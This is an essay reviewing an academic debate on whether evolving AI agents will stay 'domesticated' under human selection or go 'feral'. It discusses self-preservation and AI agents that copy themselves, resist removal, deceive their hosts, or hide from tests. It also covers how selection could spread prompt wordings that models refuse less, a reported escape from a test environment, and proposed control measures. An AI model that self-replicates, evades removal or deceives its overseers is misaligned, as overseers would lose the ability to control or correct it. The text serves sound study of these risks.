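Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. They accuse Hendrycks of changing the meaning of "natural selection" partway through his argument. He uses a minimal definition that also covers dog breeding to show that AI evolves, but his claim that evolution will make AI selfish relies on what happens among wild animals, where nobody chooses which ones breed. Dogs also varied, inherited their temperaments and reproduced at different rates, yet many breeds became meek and obedient because people killed aggressive dogs or stopped them from breeding.

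The two philosophers build on Godfrey-Smith's later idea of *Darwinian space*, in which populations can be more or less Darwinian in several respects. In the clearest cases, individuals inherit from only one or two parents, a small change in design usually makes a small difference to success, and success depends more on an individual's own features than on luck. AI development differs from these cases because companies borrow ideas from rivals, replace whole designs at once, and employ engineers who can partly predict what a change will do.

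Boudry and Friederich think the most important question is whether someone with foresight does the selecting, and that whether foresight guides the variation matters less. Even if mutations are random, a breeder who picks the gentlest puppies in every litter will end up with gentle dogs.

Their test for *domestication* is control of reproduction. Animals are domesticated if people decide which of them breed, and they go *feral* if they escape and breed on their own. House cats are only partly domesticated, since most choose their own mates. A domesticated AI system can still be dangerous, since an army could breed AI systems to kill, just as people have bred dogs to fight.

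Part of this dispute is about definitions. One could describe the genes of cocker spaniels as manipulating breeders by producing floppy ears. Boudry and Friederich reply that this adds nothing, because the breeders' taste for floppy ears already explains the result. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry ask who controlled whom when people bred cannabis for stronger effects. Both sides can agree on every fact about the plants, so no experiment could settle which description is right.

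### How much cheating a market can detect

Many companies, each making sensible choices, could still produce AI that none of them wanted. Boudry and Friederich respond to this objection by pointing to aviation and nuclear power, which both became safer while firms competed. Airlines advertised their safety records, regulators raised standards, and Pan Am's security failures before the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 contributed to its bankruptcy. Boudry and Friederich admit that AI has many more uses than a nuclear reactor and is harder to understand.

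Competition makes a product safer only if the people who choose it care about the harm it causes. Airline passengers are customers with a strong interest in avoiding crashes, whereas a scam agent harms people who are not its customers, and its owner may be satisfied with it.

Tyler Cowen wanted a formal model of such choices, and a very simple one shows what the outcome depends on. Suppose cheating agents leave 1 + b copies for every copy that an honest agent leaves, unless somebody catches and deletes them first. If the chance of being caught in each generation is d, cheats become rarer when

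(1 − d)(1 + b) < 1, which means d > b/(1 + b).

Breeders can miss most cheats and still succeed if cheating brings only a small advantage. If cheating brings 10 per cent more copies, catching one cheat in ten per generation is enough to make it a losing strategy. If it doubles the number of copies, breeders must catch more than half.

The calculation assumes that d stays the same. If some cheats are harder to catch than others, they will make up a growing share of those that remain, and d will fall. Boudry and Friederich consider a similar objection, that an AI system might understand how people select it and hide its selfish aims. They call this circular, because the system must already be selfish to have such aims.

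Hiding doesn't require aims, however. The digital organisms in Ofria's experiment evolved to stop copying during a test, though they could not plan. Boudry and Friederich's better reply is that deception would have to build up over many generations without the designers noticing and responding. Ofria noticed the hiding, and his second countermeasure worked.

### A population that nobody breeds

Boudry and Friederich don't extend their reassurance to AI systems that copy themselves without supervision. They write that if such systems competed for money and computing time, the danger could be grave, for the reasons Hendrycks gives. But they add that these systems might avoid blind evolution, since intelligent agents could plan their own development.

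This second point is doubtful by their own standard. If a thousand agents each wrote a carefully planned instruction file for the next generation, their foresight would guide the variation, but none of them would control which lineages grew. That would depend on rent, income and hosting firms. The agents' planning would replace blind selection only if one agent, or an alliance, controlled all the copying.

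Agents that escaped would at first keep the character people gave them. A reader of Boudry's essay pointed out that feral dogs still wag their tails and would usually rather lick a person than bite. *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of feral animals and plants, explains that domestication can make organisms less able to live in the wild, but that many have survived there anyway.

Similarly, an agent's model might refuse to run scams or to copy itself, as some models did in Palisade's tests. Selection among instruction files could not remove the training behind these refusals from the model's weights, but it could spread wordings that models refuse less often, or settings that switch to a model that refuses less. The effects of domestication would therefore last longest if every available model had them.

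It may also be impossible to draw a clear line between domesticated and feral agents. Lord, Larson and colleagues (2025), in *A universally applicable definition for domestication*, argue that no existing definition reliably separates domestic populations from others, and that human control explains less of domestication than people assume. Populations of agents range similarly between full control and none:

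| Population | What decides which agents multiply |
|---|---|
| Agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine | Benchmarks and rules that researchers chose |
| Commercial agents | Developers' tests, then customers' choices |
| Fine-tunes of open-weight models | The preferences of many separate users |
| Agents that buy their own servers and copies | Income, costs and removal by hosting firms |

In the last case, people influence the result without breeding anything. Rice farmers who weeded by hand pulled up the plants that looked least like rice, and over time one kind of barnyard grass came to resemble rice seedlings. The farmers chose which plants to pull, but none of them wanted a weed that was hard to spot. A hosting firm that closes suspicious accounts could select for inconspicuous agents in the same way.

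### Breeders and ecosystems

In their PNAS paper, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry draw nearly the same distinction under different names. In a *breeder scenario*, people set the criterion of success and control reproduction. In an *ecosystem scenario*, success means surviving and spreading in an open environment. They use "evolvable AI" for systems whose components, ways of learning or conditions of use can evolve.

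They think current research is moving towards the ecosystem scenario and give the Darwin Gödel Machine as an example. Boudry objects that its human designers chose the benchmarks that largely determine which agents have offspring. He is right about that system. The designers also fixed the rules for choosing parents, and no agent could secure its own place in the archive.

Their argument about speed applies to both scenarios. In a press release about the paper, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research explains that evolvable AI could pass on traits acquired during use and improve by design, without waiting for a lucky mutation. Rob Brooks, in Open Forum's *The evolution of AI*, describes how it could also acquire ready-made functions, somewhat as a person plugs a new device into a computer. A language model might predict what it needs to survive and replicate, then find and add code that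 provides it.

These shortcuts make improvement faster, but selection then explains less of it. Selection would still matter if the agents made different choices from one another. Suppose some looked for better accounting tools and others for cheaper ways to make copies. Both groups would have planned their choices, but the second might outnumber the first within months without anyone having planned that.

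Boudry quotes the three scientists' warning that evolvable AI may become dangerous long before it matches human intelligence. Parasites show that this is possible, since they manipulate hosts without understanding them. The rabies virus has only five genes, but it can make an infected dog aggressive, and the dog's bite passes the virus on. The lancet liver fluke gets into grazing animals by making an infected ant climb to the top of a blade of grass. An agent running on a weak model could likewise spread through a begging message that happened to work on people, without any understanding of why it worked.

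Müller, Steels and Szathmáry's strongest objection to the comparison with domestication is that people select AI for different traits. Farmers breed cattle for milk, which doesn't make cattle harder to control, whereas companies select AI for cognitive ability, which could eliminate the cognitive advantage that lets people stay in charge. Boudry answers that people have improved chess programs for decades without making them harder to control.

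Boudry's broader point is reasonable, because ability doesn't by itself produce a wish to escape. But a chess program is a poor guide to an agent with a bank account and a command window, since it can only choose moves. A more capable agent would be harder to stop only if its instructions, training or selection had also given it a tendency to resist.

The three scientists also think control is already scattered. A company may select for obedience, but people who download its model may then select for popularity or for the ability to attack computers or get past filters. Boudry calls this breeding by many breeders, which was normal for crops and dogs. Because breeders want different things, he expects AI to develop in many directions and not converge on one selfish type.

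That is a good reason to expect variety in traits that only some users want. A trait that helps an agent under almost any user, such as being inconvenient to remove, could still spread everywhere. Whether the process counts as breeding depends on the definition, but researchers could test whether it produces agents that are hard to remove. They could compare the most widely copied agents with similar ones that few people copied.

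### The exchange in PNAS

Boudry's case appeared in Quillette in May 2026 as *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*, and PNAS later published a condensed version, *Domesticated, Not Feral*. Müller and colleagues argued in their 2 July reply that even breeding can go wrong, because people will have to judge complex AI systems by their behaviour without understanding how they work inside. Tests of behaviour easily miss rare failures.

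An agent that did something disastrous once in 10,000 tasks would have about a 90 per cent chance of passing 1,000 test tasks without a disaster. If its owner then ran 100,000 copies, each doing ten tasks a day, they would cause about a hundred disasters a day.

Boudry replies in *What Does AI Want?* that animal breeders worked the same way for thousands of years, choosing dogs by their behaviour without knowing any genetics. That is true, but a breeder's mistake affected a few litters, whereas copying a program can spread an undetected flaw to every machine that runs it.

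The two sides also disagree about deception. Müller and colleagues think that an AI system able to deceive people could use that ability to gain the means to replicate, whether it came from evolution or training. Boudry replies that in biology, deception benefits the deceiver's own reproduction, while a chatbot's future spread doesn't depend on whether it deceives anyone. That claim seems too strong even for chatbots, since people may keep using one that flatters them. It is clearly wrong for self-copying agents, because an agent that fools its host keeps its server and can go on making copies.

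Müller and colleagues cite tests in which AI systems copied themselves, including Palisade's, as evidence that the danger is close. They describe the copying as unauthorised and say the agents exploited weaknesses on their own. But Palisade's researchers had told the agents to replicate and had planted the weaknesses. The tests show that some agents can copy themselves under favourable conditions, which is less than that description suggests.

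Boudry may also overestimate how long evolution would need. He thinks a drive for self-preservation would take thousands or even millions of generations of blind selection, as it did in animals. But he attributes the apparent deceptions of language models to their training on human writing, which enables them to act out almost any character. If so, a model can already behave as though it wanted to survive when prompted to. Selection would only have to spread an instruction that brings out this behaviour. An instruction with a 10 per cent advantage could spread in dozens of generations instead of thousands.

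Boudry would probably answer that this only looks like a drive. He writes that language models sit idle until somebody asks them for something. But a scaffold can keep prompting the model, so an agent may go on paying its hosting bills for months without a request from anyone. A hosting firm would have the same difficulty removing the agent whether or not it really wanted anything.

He has better grounds for doubting that feral AI would end civilisation. Parasites rarely wipe out their hosts, and neither malicious software nor its opponents have won permanently after decades of competition. Agents that rent servers and models also need their suppliers to stay in business. This limits the damage they could do without destroying themselves, but the limit is high. Malaria kills hundreds of thousands of people a year, though it has never come close to wiping out humanity.

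The disagreement over precaution is partly about values. Müller and colleagues want policy to assume the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion, which includes the collapse of society. Boudry objects that this ignores what people lose by giving up a technology. He blames such caution for opposition to nuclear power, which led to more deaths from air pollution, and to Golden Rice, a crop engineered to prevent vitamin A deficiency. Even so, he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. They would be more likely to disagree about a rule that also restricted useful AI, such as a ban on open-weight models.

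### Humans and AI as one evolutionary unit

People and AI might also stop being separate populations. Biologists use the term *major transition* for an event in which things that once reproduced independently became parts of a larger individual, as when single cells became parts of animals. Szathmáry, who helped develop the idea, warns in the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research release that evolvable AI could cause a new transition in which it replaces or dominates humans.

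The biologist Paul Rainey expects something closer to a merger. In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (2023), he argues that people could set up the necessary inheritance by custom. Children already resemble their parents, so parents would only need to copy the algorithms on their own AI devices to their children's. Suppose a mother's AI assistant had learned to recognise the early signs of a disease that ran in her family. If her daughter received a copy, the benefit would pass down with the genes, and selection could act on the human and the AI together. *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025) presents this as a speculative possibility that would require humans and AI to become more dependent on each other.

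This selection would be very slow because it depends on human births and deaths. At 25 years per generation, a human-AI combination with a 10 per cent advantage would need about 1,200 years to grow from 1 per cent of the population to half. Selection would also favour AI that helped its human partner have surviving children. An agent that could copy itself to a rented server would no longer need a human family to have descendants, so self-copying would weaken the link between AI and human reproduction that Rainey's argument requires.

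### How long people will control copying

Boudry and Friederich suggest that blind selection will lose importance as intelligence of any kind takes over more of the world. Boudry still thinks it plausible that self-copying AI will get loose at some point, by accident or through deliberate release. Müller and colleagues think this could happen soon. They therefore disagree mostly about how long human control will last and how well people could restore it. Both depend on technical progress and on policies that nobody has yet adopted.

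One reader of Boudry's latest essay argued that the boundary between domesticated and feral AI had collapsed, and cited as proof an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke out of an isolated test environment and hacked Hugging Face. The incident shows that a developer can lose control of its agents. It would be evidence of evolution only if the agents had also left copies that inherited different traits and multiplied at different rates.

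According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Müller and colleagues want the reproduction of AI to remain under "absolute and complete" central human control. That would be very hard to enforce on agents that only need to copy 50 KB of text and can run on a model anyone can download. But even partial control could shrink a population if it kept agents to an average of fewer than one successor each.

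Rana and Singh propose deciding which agent systems need such control by checking for five properties: the system can create new instances, later instances inherit its changes, it has a source of variation, something selects among the variants, and it can act on the outside world. According to its makers, the Automaton has at least four of these. It can copy itself, improve itself, run out of money and rent servers. Whether its copies inherit its improvements depends on which files it gives them.

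For high-impact systems, Rana and Singh also propose that developers keep records of prompts, memories, tools and merged models, so investigators can trace a variant's origin. They say agents should not rent cloud computers or deploy themselves without supervision, and each variant should carry a digital signature that its developer can revoke. These rules would work best on companies that cooperate. A person who wanted to release a self-copying agent could leave out the signature, so hosting firms would have to refuse unsigned agents for the rule to have much effect.
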